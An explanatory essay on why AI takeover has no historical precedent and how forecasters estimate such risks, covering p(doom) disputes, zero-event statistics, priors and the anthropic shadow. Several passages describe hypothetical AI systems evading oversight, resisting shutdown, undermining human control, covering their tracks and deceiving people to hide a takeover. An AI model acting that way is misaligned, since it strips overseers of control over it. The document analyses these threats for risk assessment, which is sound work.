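# Why AI takeover has no historical case studies, and how forecasters estimate the risk of unprecedented catastrophes

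## Why is there no past case of AI takeover to study?

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not anyone dies. None has ever happened, so nobody can estimate the probability of one by counting past cases, as insurers do with car crashes. Researchers publish probabilities anyway, and people outside the field have begun to ask where the numbers come from and how reliable they are.

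The question became a public dispute in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), agreed and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes both posts. Coxon's drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The same week, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots, joined the board of Anthropic's rival OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control"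 at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected to such figures because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a record of predicting one. On Gold's account, Hubinger had little to rely on beyond prior belief and judgement, whereas epidemiologists arguing about COVID had populations to study and earlier outbreaks to compare. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argued that the 10% sounds scientific and so lends authority to a claim unsupported by data.

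The people who give these estimates acknowledge their limits. Christiano described the 4% and 15% figures as a way of stating subjective beliefs, and said he had no model that produces precise or stable estimates. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose figure is 10–20%, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess. Nobody in the dispute believes that a dataset of takeovers exists, but they disagree about whether a number is worth stating without one.

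### What the numbers are about

Some of the quarrel is about words. Hubinger's number was for human extinction. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising AI systems, wrote instead of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked which outcomes those might be. It is a fair question. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. A *global catastrophe*, as forecasting panels use the term, is the death of at least a tenth of the people alive, usually within five years. Neither is the same event as a takeover, and one person can consistently give all of them different probabilities. Take an imaginary forecaster with these views about the coming decades:

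| Possible future | Probability | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take control and everyone dies within five years | 4% | takeover, extinction, existential, global |
| AI systems take control, a tenth or more die, the survivors lose any say for good | 2% | takeover, existential, global |
| AI systems take control, few die, humanity's prospects shrink for good | 4% | takeover, existential |
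| AI systems take control, few die, people live well under them | 2% | takeover |
| People use AI to build a weapon that quickly kills everyone | 1% | extinction, existential, global |
| A small group of people uses AI to hold power for ever | 4% | existential |
| An AI-assisted war or pandemic kills a tenth, and humanity recovers | 6% | global |
| None of these | 77% | none |

Adding up the rows gives 12% for takeover, 5% for extinction, 15% for existential catastrophe and 13% for global catastrophe. All four figures come from the same forecaster's unchanged beliefs. The only ordering that must hold is that extinction cannot be more probable than existential catastrophe, because it is one kind of existential catastrophe. Whether the fourth row counts as existential is debatable. Someone who considers losing control a drastic loss, however pleasant life is afterwards, would include it and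 get 17% for existential catastrophe.

The informal term *p(doom)* means a person's probability that AI causes extinction or something comparable, but people differ on which outcomes it covers. Shendruk defines it as the probability of extinction, while Scribner notes that others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The meaning of "x-risk" also varies. It is usually short for existential risk in general, but the mathematician Timothy Gowers uses it only for extinction caused by AI in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). When a colleague at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked Ryan Greenblatt for a p(doom), Greenblatt began by saying that it depends on how one makes the question precise.

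Christiano's public statements that autumn show how much an estimate depends on the exact event and conditions it covers. In September he put the risk for the coming year at 4%. In a lecture in Toronto on 10 November he put it at about 20%, but for a much wider event, in which trouble with misaligned AI stops you from going about your life because you are dead, enslaved or caught in the collateral damage. In the same lecture he gave roughly even odds of takeover if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, quoted that condition in full but left it out of the opening, which described a coin toss "over the next year or so". Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reported from the lecture that AI may *try* to take over within three years, which is different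 from succeeding. Days later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked about takeover within six to twelve months, and Christiano answered, in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. Only this last figure is directly comparable with September's 4%. The difference may mean that Christiano changed his mind, or that he holds both numbers loosely.

A forecast's time period matters as much as the event it covers. A steady risk of 4% a year would add up to 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%, over three years. Christiano's 15% therefore implies that the annual risk rises, to roughly 6% in each of the second and third years. People also sometimes change the period when they repeat a forecast. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", but Shendruk, while attacking the number, restated it as a chance that AI destroys us by 2030.

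### Why no case exists

The simplest reason is that no AI system has been capable of a takeover. According to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, cited by Scribner, today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting access to systems in the physical world and resisting shutdown. Hubinger also rated the risk from current models as low, but feared later systems able to improve themselves, according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. There would be no past cases before systems have the necessary abilities, whether the later danger is large or small. This reason may also stop applying. Christiano told Patel that there is perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything, within a year if development does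 not slow.

Even then, a second reason would remain, which is that people may be unable to act on the lessons of a completed takeover. Engineers learn from accidents because survivors can examine the wreckage and change the next design. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a review of attempts to quantify such dangers, introduces its subject with Carl Sagan's remark that theories about the end of the world do not lend themselves to experimental verification, or at least not more than once. Extinction would leave nobody to study what happened. A takeover that spared people would leave witnesses and perhaps excellent records, but if the AI systems' control lasted, the witnesses could not use what they learned to prevent it.

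Only partial events are left to study. One, earlier in 2026, was what Gibbs calls the OpenAI Hugging Face hack (Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets). Scribner also points to recent examples of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. Such incidents share steps with a takeover, such as acting without permission or getting into other people's computers, but they weren't takeovers because people kept control or regained it. Christiano told the Toronto audience that the past three to six months had brought roughly what one might expect to see shortly before something very bad. That may be right, but there are no earlier takeovers to check it against.

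### Evidence without cases

There can be evidence about a risk even when there are no past cases. An electrician who finds scorched wiring in a house that has never burned down, for example, has evidence about its risk of fire. Gold infers "there is no evidence" from "there are no cases" in writing that the probabilities come from no data, model or observations. Four terms help to keep the two ideas separate.

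A *base rate* is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. If a train ran late on 30 of the last 100 mornings, its base rate of lateness is 30%. The *reference class* is the set of cases one chooses to count, and this choice can change the base rate. The same train may have a much higher base rate of lateness if one counts only snowy mornings. A *prior* is the probability one holds before considering a piece of evidence, such as a 20% chance of rain based on the time of year, before looking outside. A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly the evidence bears on the question. If dark clouds are four times as common on mornings that turn wet as on mornings that stay dry, their likelihood ratio is 4.

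Bayes' rule updates a prior by multiplying its odds by a ratio: how much more probable the evidence would be if the event were coming than if it were not. A 20% chance of rain, for example, is odds of 1 to 4. If the evidence is 4 times as probable when rain is coming as when it is not, the odds become even, and the chance of rain rises to 50%. Forecasters can use the rule without a past case of the event, because it requires only a judgement of that ratio.

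Christiano's statement offers evidence of this sort. AI systems may soon do AI research themselves, which could make progress too fast for people to follow. Developers train their agents to get as much reward as possible, which could teach the agents to undermine human control and cover their tracks, and Christiano reads recent incidents as signs that this is more than a theoretical possibility. People can disagree about how probable each observation would be if AI stays under control. A sceptic may say that clumsy, detectable misbehaviour is common in any immature technology, so the incidents are about as likely whether or not AI stays under control. The likelihood ratio would then be close to 1, and the incidents should barely change anyone's estimate. A sceptic who argues this way accepts that there is some evidence and disputes its strength.

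When there is little evidence, the estimated probability of a takeover depends heavily on the prior. Suppose two people agree that the incidents of 2026 have a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of an eventual takeover. The person who starts from a prior of 1% ends near 4%, while the person who starts from 20% ends at 50%. Ten independent pieces of evidence of that strength would multiply the odds by about a million and raise both estimates above 99.9%, so the priors would hardly matter. Beard and colleagues point out that the exact prior is unimportant in most of science because evidence keeps correcting it, but that evidence is sparse in the study of existential risk, so priors count for far more than they should have to.

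### What a probability can rest on

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out three grounds on which a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic of an estimate.

The most familiar way to estimate a risk is from past frequencies. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, such as those in the same city, and refines this reference class by age or type of car. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on the data used, which is accurate enough for the business. As events become less like coin tosses and car crashes and more like one-off political events, the estimate depends more on which past cases the analyst considers similar. Narayanan and Kapoor say that extinction by AI has no reference class, though they add that this is a difference of degree and that no reference class is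 ever uniquely correct. In *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, Rowe and Beard (2018) observe that nobody can establish the relative frequency of human extinction because there is none on record, and that linking it to events that did happen takes some subjective judgement. Estimates of AI takeover have the same two problems.

Forecasters can estimate the probability of an event without a record of past cases if they have a model they trust. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes works out that a burglar is searching six plaster busts for one hidden jewel, and puts the chance of catching him at exactly two-thirds. He can deduce this probability because only the jewel's location is unknown. Real cases are rarely so simple, but asteroid impacts come close, because physics and data from thousands of small impacts support an estimate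 for large ones. No comparable theory covers how AI will develop, how governments will respond, or whether people will keep control.

Forecasters are left with personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers", and argue that a subjective estimate still needs to rest on past cases or a theory, but lets the forecaster avoid showing them. Beard and colleagues are less dismissive. On the Bayesian view, which treats a probability as a degree of belief, anyone who states one has to give reasons, and other people can then challenge the reasons or update the number. On the rival frequentist view, which ties probability to observed frequencies, no probability can be stated yet. By the Bayesian standard, Christiano's figures are better supported than Hubinger's, because Christiano gave an argument that readers can examine, while Hubinger's short post offered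 little beyond the lack of a plan for keeping superintelligence aligned.

How accurate an estimate must be also depends on its use. According to Rowe and Beard, predicting a catastrophe requires an accurate figure, deciding which of several dangers to tackle first requires only a ranking, and getting different groups to work together may require only a rough bound they can all accept. An estimate made for one use is easy to misuse in another. Rowe and Beard also warned that the press and policy makers tend to turn a range or a threshold into a single value, as happened when Shendruk restated Hubinger's "more than 10%" as a one in ten chance. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing the same odds of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft. The comparison conveys the stakes, but a figure from Boeing would normally rest on tests and flight records, whereas inside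 an AI laboratory, as Axios notes, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

Researchers have tried several kinds of methods to improve on a bare guess. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. Some researchers extrapolate from the frequency of past events or from smaller, similar events. Others split the catastrophe into a chain or tree of steps and combine the probabilities of each, poll experts, or run structured procedures in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's. A few argue from almost no evidence, using only humanity's position in its own history. Beard and colleagues found that no method was best for every purpose and that researchers still quoted weak estimates when sounder ones existed. For AI, they mention an attempt by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to extrapolate from past failures of AI systems.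 That attempt produced no probability, though Yampolskiy has elsewhere put the chance of doom at 99.99%.

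## What does a record without catastrophes tell us?

People have remained in control throughout every year of AI research so far. That is somewhat reassuring, and statisticians have formulas for how much reassurance to take from a run of years without a catastrophe. The formulas are easy to apply to AI, but the answers vary enormously depending on what one counts.

### Estimating a probability from zero events

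Statisticians call this a zero-numerator problem, because the observed frequency is a fraction with zero on top. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give as examples a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that has never had a fatality. The airline could still have one, so it would be a mistake to read the observed frequency of 0/n as proof that the event cannot happen.

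Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a better estimate in the eighteenth century. Suppose that an event has the same unknown probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of n trials without the event is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Laplace began by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n quiet trials each value keeps a weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, so the high values fade quickly. The average of the values that remain, weighted in this way, is

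∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2).

You get the same answer if you pretend to have seen one event and one non-event before the trials began. The statistician Harold Jeffreys preferred a starting assumption, or prior, that amounts to half an event and half a non-event, which gives 0.5/(n + 1). This estimate is lower because the Jeffreys prior puts extra weight on values of p near 0 and near 1. A record with no events all but rules out the values near 1, which leaves most of the weight near 0.

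The *rule of three* estimates how large p could be before a record without catastrophes becomes surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5% or less, the limit is where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is about 3/n. Drug regulators require companies to use this rule when nobody in a trial had a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety. If 300 patients take a drug without a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100.

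To use any of these for AI, forecasters have to decide what counts as a trial. A calendar year is the obvious unit, but it's less clear which year to start from. Histories of the field usually begin with a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, seventy years ago. Forecasters could also start in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, or count only the last three years or so, in which AI agents have become able to carry out long computer tasks on their own.

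| Years counted | Laplace, 1/(n + 2) | Jeffreys, 0.5/(n + 1) | Rule of three, 3/n | Exact 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, since 1956 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| 14, since 2012 | 6.3% | 3.3% | 21% | 19% |
| 3, with capable agents | 20% | 12.5% | 100% | 63% |

These are probabilities of a takeover in the coming year. The rule of three approximates the bound well only when n is large, so with three trials one has to solve the equation exactly. If the yearly risk had been 63%, there would still have been a one in twenty chance of three years without a takeover, so we can't exclude a risk that high at the usual standard of evidence. The 63% is therefore an upper bound, not a forecast. Lowering the bound to 1% a year would take about 300 years without a takeover.

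The choice of starting year therefore matters far more than the choice of formula. Over ten years the gap is wider still. Laplace's method gives a chance of m/(n + m + 1) that at least one event happens in the next m trials, which comes to 12% for the coming decade if the record began in 1956 and 71% if it began three years ago. The 12% is close to Evan Hubinger's figure for extinction, but only by coincidence, because the calculation uses no information about AI except the 70 years since 1956. Pocket calculators have been on sale for about 55 years without taking over the world, and the same formula gives them a 1.8% chance of doing so next year, higher than the figure for AI with a record starting in 1956.

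Laplace recognized this problem when he used the formula to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given about 5,000 years of sunrises. He added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident than the formula suggests. The formula gives an estimate for someone who knows only the count, but people who worry about AI, or don't worry about calculators, are also drawing on much other knowledge about those technologies.

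Winkler and colleagues argue that this other knowledge belongs in the prior. Their example is a new dye for medical scans. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new dye had one. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 1.8%, twelve times that of the old dye, but doctors have no reason to think the new dye is that much worse. Winkler and colleagues instead start from a prior centred on the old dye's risk of 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the new risk is less than five times as high. After the 167 patients without a reaction, they estimate the risk at 0.022%, with an upper bound of 0.11%.

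They also show that supposedly neutral priors strongly affect the result when no events have been observed. Many priors that treat high and low values of p symmetrically have respectable defenders, but after ten trials without an event, their upper 95% limits range from almost zero to 24%. The choice of prior therefore largely determines the answer, and three years of capable agents is an even smaller sample than ten trials.

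Using the upper bound as a precaution when the stakes are high can make a danger look less likely than it is. Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three for the test's unknown rate of false alarms gives a 1.8% chance that Casey had the disorder, while using a prior based on what experts knew about the test gives 5.3%. The rule of three assumed a high rate of false alarms, which made the positive result look less worrying than it was. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should be candid about the whole range of their uncertainty and leave caution for the decision itself.

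Reliability engineers face the same difficulty with equipment that has never failed. *Zero-Failure Data* (Atwood and Vaurio, 2014) describes three ways to handle it. Engineers can use pessimistic bounds like those above, borrow data from similar equipment, or break a system into parts whose failures they have seen. The last two methods use information from outside the empty record, and almost all the useful information for AI is also outside the record.

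### Davidson's attempt to discipline the choice

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) tried to use some of that information to estimate when developers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The report defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. This too had never happened, although researchers had been trying since 1956.

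The framework treats the effort to build AGI as a sequence of trials, each of which either succeeds or fails with the same unknown probability, as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains. The forecaster then has to make four choices in the open:

- the probability of success on the first trial, before any failures
- how firmly to hold that probability, expressed as a number of imaginary or "virtual" successes
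- the date from which to count failures
- what a trial is: a calendar year, a year of one researcher's work, or some increase in the computing power that goes into AI

If the first-trial probability is f and the number of virtual successes is v, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is v/(v/f + n). Laplace's formula is the special case with f = 1/2 and v = 1. It is unsuitable here because nobody should have given AGI, or an AI takeover, an even chance of arriving in the first year of research. Davidson could base a more sensible starting probability on how often researchers had achieved other ambitious technical goals. With one virtual success and a starting probability of 1 in 100 a year, seventy failures lower the estimate to 1 in 170. A starting probability of 1 in 1,000 falls only to 1 in 1,070. The lower the starting probability, the less a run of failures changes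 the estimate, because the forecaster already expected failures.

Even with a sensible start date, the estimate depends on what counts as a trial. Suppose each year of one researcher's work is a trial, and total effort grows by a fifth every year. About a sixth of all trials up to the end of next year would then take place during that year. Laplace's rule would put the chance of success in that year at about 17%, compared with 1.4% when each calendar year is a trial. Davidson's lower starting probabilities reduce these figures, but the choice of trial still matters, and faster growth in researchers or computing power still implies that AGI will arrive sooner.

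In *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021), Davidson estimated a probability of about 8% for AGI by 2036, with other plausible choices giving anything from 1% to 18%. For 2100, the central estimate was 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%. The range for 2036 is wide, but it comes from four choices that a critic can identify and dispute one at a time, whereas somebody who applies Laplace's rule to AI makes all four without noticing.

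Some critics reject the whole approach. One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objected that there was no clear first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the prior useless, not even semi-informative. The objection is partly right, because nobody ran an experiment in 1956 that might have produced AGI. The first-trial probability therefore describes how hard the forecaster thinks the problem is, not the odds of any real attempt. But forecasters who draw any conclusion from seventy years without success rely on such a number, even if they refuse to state it. The assumption that every trial has the same chance of success is harder to defend, because work on a hard problem usually builds on earlier work, and the last researcher-year before a breakthrough is much more likely to succeed than the first.

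The evidence about what AI systems can do has also changed greatly since March 2021, and Paul Christiano's recent forecast of superintelligence depends little on how many years have passed since the Dartmouth workshop. The arrival of AGI would not itself be a takeover, so Davidson's framework could at most suggest when the danger might begin.

### Quiet years before the danger begins

The formulas so far assume that every trial carries the same risk, which is probably false for AI. If no system so far has been capable of a takeover, the past seventy years don't count as seventy trials of takeover risk. Similarly, if a drug company gave a thousand patients a hundredth of the normal dose and none fell ill, it could reasonably conclude from the rule of three that the risk of illness at that dose is below 0.3%, but it would learn very little about the risk at the normal dose.

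Two imaginary forecasters, Petra and Olga, both think that AI becomes dangerous only when it far surpasses people at planning, hacking and persuasion. Petra thinks a takeover would then be 50% likely, and Olga thinks it would be 1% likely. Both were certain that the years before that point would pass without an AI catastrophe, so the likelihood ratio between their views is exactly 1. Under Bayes' rule, a bystander who gave odds on Petra's view against Olga's in 1956 should therefore have the same odds after the uneventful years since.

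*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay posted to LessWrong in February 2026, calls a probability *canonical* if all reasonable scientific approaches arrive at roughly the same value given the evidence. The chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth is canonical because telescopes keep supplying data on orbits, even in years without an impact. The essay argues that no comparable data exist for AI takeover. Another year without disaster fits equally well with a model in which AI kills everyone and one in which all goes well, so forecasters are left with their initial beliefs.

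The essay argues that the usual proposed remedy, averaging over many models, does not escape the problem because the weights in the average also depend on the forecaster's framework. It uses a measure from computer science that treats a theory as simpler, and so gives it a higher prior, if a shorter program can express it. The program's length depends on the programming language. Similarly, doom is easy to state in a framework built around misaligned optimisers, while survival is easy to state in one built around institutions that adapt. Suppose that high-risk models put the chance of doom at 80% and low-risk models put it at 5%. A framework that gives the high-risk models 90% of the weight yields an average of 72.5%, and one that gives them 10% yields 12.5%. This 60-point gap remains if the evidence cannot shift the weights.

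The arithmetic is sound, but the essay assumes what it says it "proves", that data on safe AI cannot move the priors. In its appendix, the inability of the evidence to separate the models is part of a definition, and the main theorem shows what follows if that condition holds. Whether it holds for AI depends on what the rival models predict about the years in question. The essay also claims that the priors would never wash out, even after a thousand years of safe AI. That would be true if the AI were too weak to take over, but not if the systems were superhuman. Even a model that gives superhuman systems a yearly takeover risk of only 1% implies about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through all thousand years, so hardly anyone could still believe that model after such a record.

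The essay's main example is also a poor fit. It contrasts the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compared building AGI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, who answered with a mocking parable about an asteroid. But according to the essay's own footnote, Bostrom does not rely on an estimate of the probability of doom and instead works through values from 1% to 99%. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how to decide, so their dispute cannot show that evidence has failed to settle a disagreement about the probability.

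Years without a catastrophe do count against anyone who expected one by now. Suppose that in 2023 a forecaster gave a 50% chance to AI being safe for good and a 50% chance to a takeover being certain within ten years, with each year equally likely. The chance of three years without a takeover is 100% on the safe view and 70% on the dangerous one, a likelihood ratio of 0.7. After three such years, the probability of the dangerous view falls from 50% to 41%. The forecaster is more optimistic overall, but the risk for the year ahead has risen from 5% to 5.9%, because the remaining danger is spread over seven years instead of ten. Someone who says the critics were wrong about 2024 and 2025 and someone who says the danger is closer than ever can therefore both be updating correctly on the same record.

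So the essay's conclusion holds for views like Petra's and Olga's, which agree about everything up to the present, but fails for views that made different predictions about the recent past. The debate over AI includes both kinds. The lack of a catastrophe so far counts against a forecaster who thought that agents of the 2026 level would already be uncontrollable, but barely counts against one who tied the danger to AI that can improve itself without human help. Years without a catastrophe also count less against vague warnings than against specific ones, but that doesn't make the vague warnings better forecasts.

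The essay suggests that rival camps agree beforehand on observable steps that would have to come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing power by itself. They would also agree on whether each observation should raise or lower their estimates of the risk. Otherwise, two camps may draw opposite conclusions from the same incident.

### The much longer record of human survival

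Seventy years is a short record, and people who find the risk of AI hard to take seriously sometimes point to humanity's much longer record of surviving ice ages, plagues and volcanic eruptions. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used that record to estimate how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes could be. They assumed a constant yearly rate μ, so that the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If μ were above about 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so the researchers consider such rates almost certainly ruled out. If the threshold is a one in ten chance instead, the bound is 1 in 87,000 a year. Applying that looser threshold to the two million years of the genus *Homo* gives 1 in 870,000.

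This is the rule of three with a very large n, and its assumption of a steady risk is more believable here. Other data are consistent with the result. The highest of the usual estimates of mammal extinction rates is about 1.8 per million species each year, *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and even a generous count gives only 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. One class of volcanic eruption does seem to recur more often than the strictest bound allows, once every 17,000 years by one estimate, but communities in South Africa thrived through a very large eruption of that class 74,000 years ago.

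Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that their bounds apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history, which excludes AI. They say the record cannot rule out much higher risks from modern sources such as nuclear weapons, and they advise caution before dismissing the dangers of future technology, including AGI. Humanity's 200,000 years of survival are weak evidence against an AI takeover because AI did not exist for about 199,930 of them. The bounds do give a point of comparison, since a yearly AI risk of 1 in 1,000 would be at least 14 times the total natural risk.

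### Could survivors see a dangerous past?

An old objection to arguments from survival is that if humanity had died out, nobody would be here to do the calculation, so anyone who does it will find a record of survival, however lucky it was. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gives a formula for this effect. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe happens during some period of the past, and Q the probability that humanity survives it. Among all the pasts that leave survivors, the share that contain the catastrophe is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). The paper's example is an eruption on the scale of Toba's 74,000 years ago, with P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, which gives a share of 1 in 11, or about 9%. Survivors who estimated the risk from such records would put it at 9% instead of 50%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5.

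As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates of the risk of events that would certainly kill everyone. They call the unobservable part of the past the *anthropic shadow*. It affects estimates of the risk from asteroid impacts, giant eruptions, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares, to the extent that researchers base them on traces left on Earth. It hardly affects estimates of the risk of the Earth meeting a black hole, because astronomers can base those on observations of the rest of the galaxy.

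Researchers have tried to get around this problem. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom looked at when planets form. If cosmic disasters often sterilised planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed rather late, some nine billion years after the Big Bang, which makes frequent disasters unlikely without relying on the Earth's survival as evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their own bounds by adding a step that humans must complete before they can study their past, such as developing language or writing. If extinction typically came within 1,000 years, the few who completed the step in time would have done it unusually fast, and would look back on about 1,000 years of history rather than the 200,000 that humans actually have. In the simplest model, the correction changes the bounds by less than a factor of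 two. The bounds fail only if observers need a nearly fixed and very long time to emerge, which the three researchers consider implausible.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks the correction was never needed. What we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and it does not matter in itself that we could not easily have had different evidence. Survival was less likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one, even if survivors can observe nothing else. The same reasoning applies to the philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad. A prisoner who hears fifty rifles fire and is still alive could not have observed any other outcome, but is still right to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

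The eruption example shows how the two effects cancel. We can keep the 10% chance of surviving the catastrophe and compare two hypotheses about its probability, 50% and 10%, given a record with no such event.

| What we learn | Probability if the danger was 50% | Probability if the danger was 10% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived | 55% | 91% | 0.60 |
| No catastrophe on record, given survival | 91% | 99% | 0.92 |
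| Both together | 50% | 90% | 0.56 |

Ćirković and colleagues concentrate on the middle row. If we take survival for granted, a clean record is almost equally likely under either hypothesis, so it hardly lowers the estimate. Thomas adds the top row, where survival itself counts against the more dangerous hypothesis. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.56, the same as for a harmless event that had a 50% or a 10% chance of happening and didn't happen, so the deadliness of the event makes no difference. Someone who began with even odds should now give the more dangerous hypothesis a probability of 36%.

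Philosophers have rival rules for reasoning about one's own existence, and this result holds under two of them. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist, and under the self-indication assumption, as if they were picked from all possible observers. In the discussion under Rose's (2024) forum post of the same title, a reader writing as trammell compared a yearly extinction risk of one half with a risk of one tenth, in a world that lasts two years at most. Under both rules, surviving the first year lowers the probability of the high risk from one half to 5/14, again about 36%. Lukas Finnveden replied that the two rules give different results if there are several inhabited planets. With two planets, self-sampling gives 38.5% and self-indication still gives 35.7%, so survival remains evidence of safety under both.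 A shadow of the original kind would arise only if people compared themselves solely with others living at the same stage of history, and neither commenter knew of anyone who had argued for that.

Setting the probability of something that has never happened equal to its past frequency gives zero, which is too low. This is a real mistake, and it is close to the one that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But as trammell points out, the same is true of rain in a place where it has never rained, and the remedy in both cases is a sensible prior, not a special correction for being alive. Toby Crisford had made a similar argument two years earlier in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, while describing the post as "extremely uncertain". Thomas has the stronger argument on the central point, because the formula for the anthropic shadow leaves out evidence that everyone alive has.

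### A takeover with survivors

The dispute matters less for AI than it seems to, because a takeover need not kill anyone. If AI systems had taken lasting control in 2019 and left people alive, the survivors could know that it had happened. In that case Q is 1, and the formula of Ćirković and colleagues gives an overconfidence factor of exactly 1, so even on their view the estimate needs no correction. The imaginary forecaster who put takeover at 12% gave only 4 of those 12 points to futures in which everyone dies, so the shadow could apply to at most a third of the estimate.

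For a takeover that killed everyone, Q would be zero and the anthropic shadow would be strongest. If Thomas is right, a record without takeovers would still be as informative as it is for any other event. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, it would provide no evidence about the risk. The practical difference is small, because three years of capable agents provide little evidence even if Thomas is right. Ćirković and colleagues say that it is generally hard to learn about human-made hazards from the statistics of deep history, which contains hardly any of them.

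People who survived an AI takeover might not recognise that it had happened, so a record with no detected takeovers could still contain one. In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a treatment had no harmful effects to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. An AI system that gained control by deceiving people would have good reason to keep evidence of it out of the record. This is a weak concern today, because people can still shut systems down and retrain them, and they do. The concern would grow as systems became better at hiding what they do. Years without a detected takeover would therefore become less reliable as evidence at about the time when they began to test the danger that people fear.

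Even an open takeover might be hard to classify, because the loss of control has to be permanent to count. The LessWrong essay points out that no finite period of observation can confirm this, since people might always regain control later. Witnesses could know that AI systems were in charge and still disagree, decades later, about whether to record it as the first takeover or as a long crisis.

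## Which past events resemble AI takeover closely enough to count?

Forecasters who learn little from the absence of AI takeovers can count other past events instead, such as encounters between a species and a more capable one, inventions that frightened people, or conquests of empires by a few hundred outsiders. AI resembles each of these in some way, but the frequency of disaster ranges from almost zero to two in three, depending on which events they count.

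Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such groups the *reference class problem*. A seventy-year-old man who smokes and swims every day belongs with the seventy-year-olds, the smokers and the daily swimmers, and each group has its own death rate. The narrowest group that contains him can't give an insurer a useful death rate, because he is its only member and he is still alive. The problem is most obvious for people who define probability as frequency, but the philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that versions of it affect rival definitions too.

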